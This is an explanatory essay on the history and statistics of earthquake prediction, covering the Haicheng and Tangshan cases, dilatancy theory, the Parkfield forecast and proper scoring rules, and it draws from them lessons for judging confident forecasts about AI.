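# What failed earthquake prediction teaches about judging confident AI forecasts

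## Predictions, forecasts and how each is scored

Companies, researchers and commentators often predict, sometimes with great confidence, what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do by a certain year, or what harm it will have done by then. Listeners can seldom judge the technical reasoning behind these predictions, and equally qualified experts may hold opposite views. But listeners can check whether the speaker has specified which event would count, by what date, who will decide whether it happened, and how probable it is. They can also check how probable the event was anyway and how the speaker's earlier predictions turned out.

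Seismology is a useful place to see such checks at work. Seismologists have argued for more than half a century about whether anyone can predict earthquakes. Lives are at stake if a warning fails to come, and false alarms are expensive. Instruments record every sizeable earthquake, so others can check a prediction without relying on the person who made it. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (Zhuang and Sornette, 2026) traces how the argument changed. In 1997 Robert Geller and colleagues held that reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was unlikely ever to be practically useful. Max Wyss answered that earthquakes might still be partly predictable and that scientists should find out how far. After a seven-week debate in the journal *Nature* in 1999, the field moved from asking whether prediction is possible to measuring how well a given method predicts. The same measurements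 might also help people judge AI forecasts. It is less clear how far they apply, because earthquakes resemble earlier earthquakes, while much of what people forecast about AI has never happened before.

### Prediction and forecast

The US Geological Survey (USGS) distinguishes four terms in its explainer *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. An early warning goes out after an earthquake has begun and reaches people seconds to tens of seconds before the shaking does. An earthquake probability is the long-term chance of an earthquake of a certain magnitude, which seismologists calculate mostly from the average rate of past earthquakes. For example, USGS gives the Los Angeles area a 60 percent chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake within 30 years. A forecast is also a probability, but for a shorter period, and USGS generally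 uses the term for aftershocks. A prediction must name the date and time, the location and the magnitude. According to USGS, no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake.

Even seismologists often confuse "prediction" and "forecast", according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025). *Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) notes that some people distinguish them by duration, calling a statement about the coming weeks a prediction and one about a year or more a forecast. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a panel of ten geoscientists that the Italian government appointed after a deadly earthquake at L'Aquila in 2009, distinguishes them by whether they give a probability. Its *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) defines a prediction as a definite statement that an earthquake of a given size will or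 will not happen in a given place and period, and a forecast as a probability, above zero and below one, for the same event. This distinction is more useful for judging claims because it depends on whether the speaker has quantified the uncertainty. Outside seismology, "forecast" is also the general word for any claim about the future.

Someone who predicts an earthquake declares an alarm, which is the place and period in which they expect it. An earthquake inside the alarm is a hit, an alarm with no earthquake is a false alarm, and an earthquake outside any alarm is a miss.

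Some seismologists now see the difference between a prediction and a forecast as one of degree. USGS's *The nature of earthquake prediction* (2003) calls prediction "inherently statistical" and the demand for an exact time, place and magnitude unrealistic. In practice, scientists begin with a long-term forecast and narrow the window as data allow. *Developing, Testing, and Communicating Earthquake Forecasts*, a 2024 review by Mizrahi, Dallo and colleagues, equates predicting an earthquake with forecasting it at a probability that decision-makers consider high.

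The Commission had already described how to turn a forecast into a prediction by choosing a threshold and declaring an alarm whenever the probability rises above it. But this loses information, because a mayor who hears only "alarm" cannot tell a 51 percent chance from a 99 percent one. Large earthquakes over short periods pose a worse problem. Their probabilities typically stay below 1 percent a day, so with a low threshold nearly all the alarms are false, and with a high one nearly all the earthquakes are missed. A forecast at those levels can still help people make decisions. *Forecasts and predictions, what's the difference?* (Jack, 2018), written for New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service, gives the example of deciding when to put precious items back on the shelves after a big shock.

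### Two regularities behind earthquake forecasts

Seismologists can forecast at all because earthquakes follow two statistical patterns. The first, which Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter described in 1944, concerns size. If N is the number of earthquakes above magnitude M in some region and period, then

log₁₀ N = a − bM

where a reflects how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. With b = 1, each step down in magnitude brings ten times as many earthquakes. Over the long run an active fault system therefore produces roughly 10,000 magnitude 2 earthquakes for every magnitude 6. The rule lets seismologists estimate the rate of rare large earthquakes by counting common small ones, although it must break down at some upper size, because faults are finite, and the Commission warns that this limit is hard to estimate.

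The second pattern concerns time. Earthquakes cluster, and after a large one the aftershocks come thick at first and then thin out. Fusakichi Omori published the rule in 1894 and Tokuji Utsu later generalised it:

aftershocks per day = k / (t + c)^p

Here t is the time since the first shock, k sets the overall number of aftershocks, c is a correction ranging from seconds to minutes, and p is about 1. So the aftershock rate after ten days is about a tenth of the rate after one day, and after a hundred days it is about a hundredth. Larger shocks have more aftershocks, and aftershocks can trigger their own. The standard model of clustering, ETAS ("epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), combines these rules and treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. USGS estimates that, worldwide, an earthquake has about a 5 percent chance of being followed within a week by a larger one nearby.

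Together, the two patterns can greatly raise the probability of a large earthquake and still leave it small. In an illustration from the Commission, the long-term rate gives a 0.01 percent chance of a large earthquake in some small area and period, and a burst of small shocks raises it to 1 percent. That is a hundredfold increase, but there is still a 99 percent chance that no large earthquake will happen. Someone who announces after every such burst that there is no danger will nearly always be right, without knowing any more about earthquakes than someone who announces a disaster each time and is nearly always wrong.

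### How vague predictions come true by chance

Some predictions are so general that an earthquake will always fit them. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days.

Suppose that earthquakes above a certain size strike a region at random times, at an average rate r of two a year. Cut a window of length t into n short pieces. Each piece has a chance of about rt/n of containing an earthquake, so the chance that all n stay quiet is (1 − rt/n)^n, and this approaches e^(−rt) as the pieces get shorter. The chance of at least one earthquake is whatever remains:

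P = 1 − e^(−rt)

For a window of six months, rt = 1, so the probability of at least one earthquake is P = 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. A person who knows nothing about the region can predict an earthquake "within six months" and be right about that often.

That person can raise the chance of success further without learning anything. Stretching the window to a year raises it to 86 percent. Lowering the minimum magnitude by one has a larger effect, because the rate goes up tenfold under Gutenberg and Richter's rule, and the six-month chance passes 99.99 percent. Narrower claims are much less likely to succeed by luck. The chance falls to 15 percent if the window shrinks to one month, and to about 10 percent if the window stays at six months but the minimum magnitude rises by one. The geophysicist David Jackson did the same calculation in *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, a paper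 for a 1995 colloquium, for earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in a large area around California. They occur there about 1.5 times a year, so a prediction of at least one in the coming year has a 78 percent chance of success, and its success would lend little support to the theory behind it.

A prediction or forecast has to beat a baseline, which seismologists call the null hypothesis or the reference model. The simplest baseline is the chance that the event would have happened anyway. A fair baseline has to be chosen carefully, because the formula above assumes random timing and real earthquakes cluster. Anyone who predicts more earthquakes just after a big one will beat that baseline using only Omori's rule. The Commission names this as a common way to inflate a method's apparent success, and the statistical tests that seismologists later applied to alarms have to allow for it.

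Anyone who hears a forecast of "a major AI breakthrough within a year" should likewise ask how many events of the past few years would have qualified. If several a year would have, the forecast will probably come true even if the forecaster has no skill, as with the magnitude 4 earthquake.

### Calibration, skill and two scores

Forecasts need to be scored differently from predictions, because a 70 percent forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event occurs. One measure is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given a 70 percent chance should happen about 70 percent of the time. Another measure is skill, which is how much better the forecaster does than the baseline. The Commission gives the example of a forecast that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy next year. This forecast is extremely reliable (the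 Commission's word for well calibrated) but shows no skill, because any forecast based on Italy's average rate would also put the chance close to 100 percent.

Forecasters commonly measure performance with two scores. Let p be the stated probability, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − x)². The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) reverses the signs and doubles the Brier score, which leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.

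If a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance of an earthquake and none occurs, the Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 and the log score is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Log, event happens | Log, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
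| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier and log scores penalize a confident forecast much more when it is wrong than they reward it when it is right. Someone who always says 90 percent must be right more than 70 percent of the time to get a better Brier score than someone who always says 50 percent. For the log score, the threshold is 73 percent.

Both scores also reward forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is q, a forecast of p has an average Brier score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by shading the number up or down. Statisticians call such a score proper. Earthquake testers had also ranked models with a third score, which works like a betting pool. Serafini and colleagues proved that it is generally not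 proper, so a worse forecast can score better on average than the true one.

The two scores differ sharply for forecasts at or near 0 and 100 percent. Someone who says 100 percent and is wrong gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log score. Serafini and colleagues considered an event with a true probability of 0.1 percent, a realistic level for a damaging earthquake in a small area over a short time. On the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats, on average, every forecast above 0.2 percent. On the log score, zero is the worst possible forecast, because the event eventually occurs and the penalty is then infinite. The log score therefore punishes false reassurance about rare disasters more severely, but a single surprise can outweigh years of good forecasts.

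Good calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything useful. If a region has a damaging earthquake in 10 months out of every 100, a forecaster who says "10 percent" every month is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.09. But that forecast is the baseline, so its skill is zero. A second forecaster says 40 percent in 20 of those months, 8 of which have earthquakes, and 2.5 percent in the other 80, 2 of which have earthquakes. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.0675, a quarter lower than the baseline's, because she can tell dangerous months from quiet ones. Zhuang and Sornette make the same point with the log score. A process that runs at a constant average rate is the most random one possible for that rate, and a forecaster who knows only the rate gains no information over the baseline. Any skill in earthquake forecasting comes from variation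 around the average, and most of the variation over time is clustering.

Someone forecasting AI can be well calibrated in the same empty way, for instance by giving every proposed breakthrough a probability equal to the share of past proposals that came true. Calibration is worth checking, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster can tell which technologies, or which years, are more likely to produce a breakthrough.

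### Unfalsifiable, unverified and refuted claims

This arithmetic works only on claims that can be checked. "A great earthquake will strike California one day" is unfalsifiable because it has no end date, so no stretch of quiet, however long, could count against it. "AI will soon change everything" is also unfalsifiable, since neither "soon" nor "everything" has a limit. Such claims may well be true, but the speaker earns no credit as a forecaster when something happens that seems to fit, because no outcome could have proved them wrong.

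An unverified claim can be tested but hasn't been, either because its date has not arrived or because nobody went back to check. An extreme example is the 1976 statement by an American scientific panel, in *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?* (National Academies Press), that certain densely populated areas of California would almost certainly have a great earthquake within the next 100 to 200 years. The deadline makes the claim testable, but none of the panel's members will be alive when it arrives. Listeners sometimes wrongly treat an unverified claim as discredited, and its supporters sometimes wrongly treat it as having survived a test.

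A claim is refuted when the outcome contradicts it under rules that were clear beforehand. One failure is enough to refute a flat prediction, but the theory behind it often survives because, as Jackson observed, few scientists would completely reject a theory over a single failure. A probability forecast is harder to refute. When a 90 percent forecast fails, the forecaster can fairly reply that one in ten should. That reply is less convincing if five or more out of ten independent 90 percent forecasts fail, since the chance of so many failures would be about one in 600 if the probabilities were right. Seismologists have built formal tests on this reasoning for forecasts that modellers submit before the earthquakes happen.

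People also shift a claim from one of these conditions to another after the event. USGS describes predictors who claim success when an earthquake remotely fits, even though its place, time or size was wildly different from what they had announced. The remedy is a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance that states what will count. The 1976 panel wanted predictions to state a level of confidence and to be precise enough for anyone to judge their success or failure readily. It also wanted scientists to record failures as carefully as successes. Jackson wrote a sample prediction to show how much detail this takes. It covers earthquakes of moment magnitude 6.0 or more, at a depth of less than 20 kilometres, inside stated lines of latitude and longitude, between midnight Greenwich time on 1 January 1996 and the same moment a year later. It also names the two catalogues to use for the magnitude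 and position, and the date on which to consult them, because catalogues disagree and their keepers revise them. An equally careful claim about AI would name the task, the test and the pass mark, the amount of human help allowed, the closing date, and a judge other than the person who made the claim.

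## The Haicheng success and the Tangshan failure

The best-known claim of a successful earthquake prediction comes from China. On the evening of 4 February 1975, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck near Haicheng, a city of 90,000 people in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, and destroyed or seriously damaged almost 90 percent of its buildings. Months later, the Chinese government announced that its seismologists had predicted the earthquake and so saved many lives. Many foreign scientists accepted this. The USGS once called the prediction "an extraordinary achievement" and thought there would probably have been 100,000 casualties without it.

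For nearly three decades, outsiders could not check the claim. *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006) recounts how Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues then obtained formerly classified documents and reached key participants. Their 2006 reconstruction is messier than the official story, but it does not support the suspicion that the Chinese made the whole thing up.

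### What people in Liaoning said and did beforehand

On 29 June 1974 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a medium-term earthquake warning. It sent regional leaders a scientific report on the danger in north China and around the Bohai Sea, and told them to strengthen their earthquake offices. Seismologists expected a shock of magnitude 5 to 6 near the northern Bohai within about two years. The circular went to Beijing, Tianjin, Inner Mongolia and three other provinces as well as Liaoning.

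After a magnitude 5.2 shock on 22 December, the provincial earthquake office predicted another of about magnitude 5 by 5 January 1975. No such earthquake came, and 600 oilfield workers had stayed away from work because of the false alarm, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*, which draws on the 2006 study.

From 1 to 3 February the area had 33 small earthquakes, and on the morning of the 4th it had a magnitude 5.1 shock, the strongest so far. Seismologists call such shocks foreshocks if a larger earthquake follows nearby. Beijing Review (2013), a Chinese state magazine, reports that the provincial government issued a warning that morning and ordered residents to evacuate. Only some local officials sent out evacuation orders, but many people who received no order left home anyway because the shaking had frightened them. Yingkou County, next to Haicheng,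 was unusually well prepared. The head of its earthquake office, a former army officer named Cao Xianqing, had already organised rescue and transport teams, winter clothing and more than 55,000 pounds of baked food. In one Yingkou village the film projectionist showed movies outdoors to get people out of their houses.

Wang and colleagues found no official short-term prediction, although individual scientists had made one. They concluded that the foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate. People had reported many other signs that winter, including odd animal behaviour, tilting ground and changes in well water, but nearby irrigation had caused some of these. The geologist Li Ping told Beijing Review that the ground-deformation measurements behind the prediction lay within the margin of error.

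One individual prediction looks astonishing. At 4 p.m. on 4 February, Jiang Chentian, who worked at the seismographic observatory, wrote that an earthquake above magnitude 5 would strike between 7 and 8 p.m. Jiang based this on electric currents in the ground, and the earthquake came at 7:36. The magnitude was easy to get right, since by Gutenberg and Richter's rule shocks above 5 are about 200 times as common as shocks above 7.3, and the area had already had a shock above 5 that morning. Predicting the hour was much harder. To know whether the currents helped, we would need all of Jiang's earlier predictions and those of every colleague watching an instrument that day.

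Wang and colleagues regarded the Haicheng prediction as legitimate, but also as "a blend of confusion, empirical analysis, intuitive judgement, and good luck". That seems fair, because people in the area had a reason to expect a large earthquake and some of them acted on it in time, but no responsible body had specified a place, time and magnitude that anyone could later check.

It is also hard to tell how many lives the evacuation saved. Some early accounts put the deaths below 300, Beijing Review gives 1,328, and the 2006 study gives 2,041. The two higher figures are consistent. According to IKCEST's *The situation of earthquake in Liaoning Province in 1975* (2018), the earthquake killed 1,328 people directly, the cold killed 372 and fires killed 341, a total of 2,041. Any figure for how many would have died without an evacuation is a guess. Many of the region's wood-framed houses withstood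 the shaking fairly well. The most dangerous buildings were newer ones of unreinforced concrete and brick, mostly schools, offices and shops that were empty by early evening.

### Tangshan

At 3:42 a.m. on 28 July 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake levelled the industrial city of Tangshan, in Hebei province. The authorities had not known that a fault ran beneath the city, and they gave no official warning. The official death toll is about 242,000, and other estimates run as high as 650,000. No foreshocks had occurred in the preceding months, so the one sign that had prompted people to act at Haicheng was missing.

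Several people have since argued that the authorities ignored good warnings. Taipei Times (2006) reported the findings of Zhang, a writer who lost two relatives in the earthquake and interviewed many surviving experts. According to Zhang, a local seismologist named Huang predicted in writing on 14 July that an earthquake of magnitude 5 or above would strike between 15 July and 5 August. Zhang said another local seismologist, Tian Jinwu, also predicted the earthquake correctly. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (Peng, 2008) treats Tangshan as a case of negligence. The politics of the time make neglect believable. Mao was dying, rival factions controlled different parts of the government, and the first public report on the disaster took three years to appear.

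Even if the documents are genuine, they don't show that officials could have known which warning to trust. Huang's window was narrow, but shocks above magnitude 5 are about 600 times as common as shocks above 7.8. China's monitoring effort also included some 35,000 amateur groups, according to *Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* (2020). If each group made one independent prediction with a one in 10,000 chance of coming true by luck, the expected number of lucky hits would be 3.5. The chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−3.5), or 97 percent, so someone searching the files after the earthquake could almost certainly have found a correct prediction.

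*Revisiting the predictability of the Haicheng and Tangshan earthquakes* makes a more careful case that there were warning signs. It pools many kinds of reported anomalies, from well levels to magnetism, and finds that their number accelerated before both earthquakes. This is a retrospective fit, meaning that the method matches events that were already known when it was built. The list also leaves out stations that recorded nothing unusual, and many of the signals confused seismologists at the time. A fair test would count how often anomalies accelerated in the same way without an earthquake following.

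### Swelling rocks and slow waves

Foreign seismologists were ready to believe that the Haicheng earthquake had been predicted partly because many thought they already understood the physics. In the laboratory, rock under heavy stress swells before it breaks because small cracks open inside it. This swelling is called dilatancy. Caltech compared it to stepping on wet sand, which rearranges the grains and widens the gaps between them, so the sand looks drier and becomes firmer. In 1973 Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal applied the idea to earthquakes in their dilatancy-diffusion theory. In this theory, cracks open around a stressed fault faster than water can fill them, which temporarily strengthens the rock. Water then seeps in, the rock weakens again, and the fault slips.

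Seismologists could test the theory by timing earthquake waves. An earthquake sends out fast compression waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). In ordinary rock, an S wave takes about 1.73 times as long as a P wave to cover the same distance. Open, dry cracks slow the P wave more than the S wave, so this ratio should fall and then recover as water returns. If the S wave takes 10 seconds, the P wave normally arrives 4.2 seconds earlier, but at a ratio of 1.5 it arrives only 3.3 seconds earlier. The anomaly should also last longer before larger earthquakes, because water takes longer to seep through a larger volume of rock. Caltech researchers found that its duration grew with the square of the fault's size, so a fault ten times as long would give a hundred times as much warning.

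Soviet seismologists had reported such changes first. Sykes heard about them in Moscow and asked Aggarwal, then a doctoral student, to look for them in records of small earthquakes around Blue Mountain Lake in New York State. According to Time's *FORECAST*, Aggarwal found the same pattern. In July 1973 the lake area became active again, and the group could watch the ratio as it changed. Aggarwal, Sykes and colleagues (1975) report in *Spatial and temporal variations in ts/tp and in P wave residuals* that it fell from 1.73 to about 1.5 over two or three days. On 1 August they predicted an earthquake, and one occurred within days. Researchers also credited the method with predicting an earthquake near Riverside, California, in 1974.

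These two informal successes were thin evidence. The Blue Mountain Lake shock had a magnitude of only 2.6, and it came when small shocks were common anyway. Expectations were still very high. In 1971 Don Anderson, head of Caltech's Seismological Laboratory, said that with enough funds it would be possible to forecast an earthquake in a given area "within a week", according to Nautilus' *The last of the earthquake predictors*. In October 1973 The Spectator said that the crucial breakthroughs had been made and only their practical application remained. Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977 with prediction among its aims. Nautilus reports that USGS spent over half its research budget on prediction in 1978, but Scholz remembers prediction's share as no more than 20 percent of the USGS-run part of the national programme.

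The wave-speed idea then did badly in better tests. Measuring wave speeds from earthquakes requires estimating where and when each one started, and an error in those estimates can look like a change in the rock. Quarry blasts avoid most of this problem because their positions are known, and studies that used them found no such changes. Boore, McEvilly and Lindh (1975) found no velocity precursor to the 1966 earthquake at Parkfield, one of the largest in central California since 1906, though they allowed that the altered zone might not coincide with the whole rupture. Jim Whitcomb of Caltech had reported that waves slowed and then recovered before the 1971 San Fernando earthquake near Los Angeles. According to LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists*, he later saw them slow again nearby. A 1976 prediction of a magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 earthquake near Los Angeles was based on such an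 anomaly, but the earthquake did not occur.

The early results also depended on choices that researchers made in hindsight. According to a National Academies report of the period, they had carried out most of the velocity studies after the earthquakes. Anyone who already knows the date of an earthquake can choose the stations, the starting point and the amount of smoothing that make a dip appear before it. A later analysis of two California earthquakes attributed the reported changes partly to this kind of selection. It was also doubtful that laboratory results applied to the Earth, because a test sample is a small piece of rock, whereas a fault can run for many kilometres and has usually broken before. Later work found so little dilatancy in the field that it could hardly serve as a warning.

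Scholz (1997), in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, called the California tests half-hearted and their results inconclusive. He complained that colleagues had accepted the negative verdict too eagerly because they already distrusted prediction. That is a reasonable complaint about how the field behaved, but the theory's supporters had claimed a working method, and it was their job to show that it worked on earthquakes that had not yet happened.

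### How many false alarms a foreshock warning costs

Foreshocks are a better candidate, since they did help at Haicheng. Suppose officials in southern California declared an alarm after every shock of magnitude 3 or more. Jones (1985), in *Foreshocks and time-dependent earthquake hazard assessment in southern California*, found that a larger shock follows within five days and 10 kilometres about 6 percent of the time. Out of 100 alarms, about 6 would be hits and 94 false, or roughly 16 false alarms for each hit.

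Even that is generous, because a magnitude 3.1 shock after a magnitude 3.0 counts as a hit and nobody needs to evacuate for it. For a main shock of magnitude 5 or more, the cost depends on what sets off the alarm:

| Alarm after a shock of | Event that counts as a hit | Chance | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 3 or more | Any larger shock | 6% | About 16 |
| Magnitude 3 or more | Main shock of magnitude 5 or more | Under 1% | More than 99 |
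| Magnitude 5 or more | Main shock of magnitude 5 or more | 6.5% | About 14 |

The rule would also miss many earthquakes. *Foreshocks (1966-1980) in the San Andreas system, California* examined 20 main shocks of magnitude 5 or more and found immediate foreshocks before only 7 of them. Combined with the second row of the table, this means a magnitude 3 trigger would have caught 7 earthquakes, missed 13, and raised about 700 false alarms. These figures are approximate because the two studies used different windows.

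Looking for weaker foreshocks over longer periods reduces the number of missed earthquakes. Chen and Shearer (2015), in *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering*, counted any foreshock within 30 days and 5 kilometres and found at least one before 53 percent of main shocks. PreventionWeb's *Faint foreshocks foretell California quakes* reports that researchers using a catalogue of more than 1.8 million earthquakes found foreshocks before nearly three-quarters, although other estimates for the region are as low as a quarter. But with a lower threshold, many more shocks also set off an alarm, and nobody can tell which are foreshocks until a larger earthquake follows.

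Jones found that a magnitude 3 shock briefly raises the chance of a larger one nearby by several orders of magnitude. But the larger shock is most likely to come within the first hour, and an evacuation can easily take longer.

### What a single hit can show

Haicheng shows that foreshocks can give people enough time to get outdoors before a large earthquake, and that prepared local officials can use that time. A single case can't show how often such a warning would work, because that also depends on the false alarms and the misses. The known record around Haicheng includes at least one false alarm, in January 1975, and one miss, at Tangshan. A complete record would probably look worse. In 1999 China reportedly tightened its rules on unofficial earthquake warnings after more than 30 in three years, none of them accurate.

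How much a successful prediction should change people's minds depends on how they heard about it. Suppose a method with real skill would predict a particular earthquake correctly half the time, and guesswork would do so 5 percent of the time. If someone picks the method beforehand and it succeeds, the odds that it has skill go up tenfold. If people heard about the method only because it succeeded, and thousands of others were also trying, the odds hardly change, because some success was nearly certain with or without skill. Similarly, when a commentator becomes famous for predicting one AI breakthrough, that success is little evidence of skill until someone also counts the breakthroughs they predicted that never happened and the ones they failed to predict.

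## The Parkfield earthquake that missed its window

Ten years after the Haicheng earthquake, two USGS seismologists published a forecast for Parkfield, a tiny town on California's San Andreas fault, about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, expected an earthquake of about magnitude 6 there before 1993, with 95 percent confidence. They called this a prediction, although by the International Commission's definition it was a forecast. The earthquake came in September 2004.

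### Six dates and a straight line

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck near Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The gaps between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, and averaged 21.9. Bakun and Lindh believed that these were characteristic earthquakes, which break the same stretch of fault in the same way each time. Such earthquakes share a magnitude, location, rupture length and type of fault movement, and sometimes even a starting point and direction of rupture. If they were right about Parkfield, seismologists who had studied the 1966 earthquake already knew most of what they needed to know about the next one except its date.

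The evidence for repetition was good for the later earthquakes. Distant stations had recorded nearly identical seismograms in 1922, 1934 and 1966. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had also apparently started at the same point and ruptured southeast, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. The evidence for the earlier earthquakes was weaker. No seismograms could show where the 1881 and 1901 earthquakes began. The 1857 entry referred to foreshocks of a far larger earthquake, and Bakun and Lindh admitted that the details were uncertain.

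They explained the timing with a simple physical model. Plate movement loads the fault at a steady rate, which they took as 2.8 centimetres a year, and each earthquake releases about 60 centimetres of slip, so the fault needs about 21 years to build up what it released. In the simplest version of this idea, equal slips should lead to equal waits, but the Parkfield dates already contradicted that. The fault seemed to have slipped by similar amounts in 1922 and 1934, yet the next earthquake came 12 years after the first and 32 years after the second.

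Bakun and Lindh therefore adjusted the model. In their version, the fault must break when the stress reaches a fixed limit, so an earthquake can never come late, but a nearby shock can occasionally set off an earthquake early. They treated 1934 as an early earthquake, perhaps triggered by a magnitude 5.0 shock 55 hours before it. Because the 1934 earthquake released the usual amount of stress from a lower starting level, the fault then needed longer than usual to reach the limit again. This explains why the next earthquake didn't come until 1966, 44 years after the one in 1922, or twice the mean interval.

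To estimate the next date, they numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, left out number 5 (1934), and fitted a straight line to the other five:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

The line puts the seventh earthquake at the beginning of 1988. The 95 percent confidence interval, 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, ends early in 1993.

### What leaving out 1934 did to the window

The width of that interval depends mainly on how far the past earthquakes fall from the line. The typical distance is about a year without the 1934 earthquake and 4.4 years with it. The same calculation on all six dates gives 1983.2 ± 16.6 years, a window more than three times as wide. It runs from just after the 1966 earthquake to the end of 1999, almost five years before the next earthquake. More than half of that window had passed when Bakun and Lindh published.

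Both versions assume that earthquakes on the fault follow a regular schedule, so a late one does not delay those after it. One could equally assume that the wait starts over after each earthquake. The next interval is then another draw from the same distribution as the previous five, which have a mean of 21.9 years and a standard deviation of 7.2. If that distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the window becomes 1988.4 ± 21.8 years.

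| Treatment of the dates | Central date | 95 percent window | Includes September 2004? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable, 1934 left out | 1988.0 | 1982.8 to 1993.2 | No |
| Fixed timetable, 1934 included | 1983.2 | 1966.6 to 1999.9 | No |
| Clock restarts each time, all dates | 1988.4 | 1966.6 to 2010.2 | Yes |

The last row has almost the same central date as the published forecast, but its window is four times as wide. Anyone using it in 1985 could have said little more than that an earthquake was likely within 25 years.

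Bakun and Lindh disclosed in the notes at the end of the paper that they had left out the 1934 earthquake, and they called the significance of the 95 percent interval "extremely limited" because the sample was small. In the same note, they reported a separate analysis in which the chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993 was 67 percent, compared with 31 percent if earthquakes struck at random at the average rate. But 95 percent became the public figure, and few people outside the field would have read the note.

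The criticism also began before the window closed. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, called the explanation of 1934 ad hoc and estimated that a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60 percent, plus or minus 20, for 1985 to 1993. The deadline was also too late, because half of the interval's 5 percent allowance for error covered an early earthquake, which everyone knew by 1985 had not happened. Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, calculated that correctly putting the whole allowance at the late end would have made the time limit October 1991.

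### Uncertainty inside a model and about the model

The margin of 5.2 years answers a narrow question. If the fault keeps to a timetable, and if 1934 was an exception, how far might the next earthquake fall from the line? It leaves out the chance that the fault does not behave like that at all. A forecaster can include that chance by averaging over the possible models. If w is the probability that the preferred model is right, then

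overall probability = w × (probability under the model) + (1 − w) × (probability under the alternative)

If the timing were random, the chance of an earthquake in the window would have been 31 percent. A forecaster in 1985 who thought the timetable and random timing equally likely would have forecast 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 31 = 63 percent. One who was 80 percent sure of the timetable would have forecast 82 percent. A forecaster could say 95 percent overall only by being certain of the timetable model, which was based on five data points and one exception.

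Other models gave very different probabilities. Roeloffs and Langbein, in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, compared estimates of the chance that the overdue earthquake would come before 1995, given that it had not come by October 1993. A distribution that one team had based on the intervals between characteristic earthquakes on many faults worldwide, which vary fairly little, gave 30 percent. Parkfield's own intervals vary more and gave 15 percent. A search of historical sources had found two smaller earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, that may have belonged to the sequence, and including them lowered the estimate to 9 percent.

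Forecasters disagreed about what the continuing quiet meant. Stress was building on the fault, so on physical grounds the danger should have been rising. But a long gap is also evidence that long gaps are normal at Parkfield, and Davis, Jackson and Kagan had shown in 1989 that a statistical model updated with this evidence gives a lower probability of an earthquake in the next year as the wait goes on. Roeloffs and Langbein pointed out that five intervals are too few to define a statistical distribution. Extrapolated AI trends, such as those behind the dated scenario *AI 2027*, have much the same problem if the stated margin covers only the scatter around one chosen curve.

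### Official approval and an empty window

According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993), the forecast was the first earthquake prediction approved by the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, which reviewed such claims for the government. A similar Californian council also approved it. In April 1985 the director of the USGS wrote to the governor of California about the possible earthquake, and the USGS and the state each provided a million dollars for instruments.

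Scientists then surrounded the fault with seismometers, strain meters in boreholes, creep meters to measure slow slip, magnetometers, water-level gauges and a laser that could detect a change of about a millimetre over several kilometres. By 1993 there were 28 observational networks. They were meant to record a sizeable earthquake from close range and, if possible, to warn of it up to three days ahead.

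The short-term warnings were more carefully worded than the main forecast. At the highest alert level, USGS would tell the state's emergency office that there was a 37 percent chance of the predicted magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. The system's designers expected such an alert about every 55 months, with about two in three being false alarms. The first came on 20 October 1992, after a magnitude 4.7 shock, and expired without a larger earthquake. A second, in November 1993, was also a false alarm. Neither counts heavily against the system, because its designers had said in advance how often they expected false alarms.

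The official window closed on 31 December 1992 without a magnitude 6 earthquake. The council had already appointed a working group to find out why, and its 1994 review, USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, blamed the chosen model. The model had allowed the forecasters to ignore the 1934 earthquake, and ignoring it made the window narrow. Later measurements had also shown that the model was too simple for Parkfield. The working group added that the forecast should have included the probability that its assumptions were correct.

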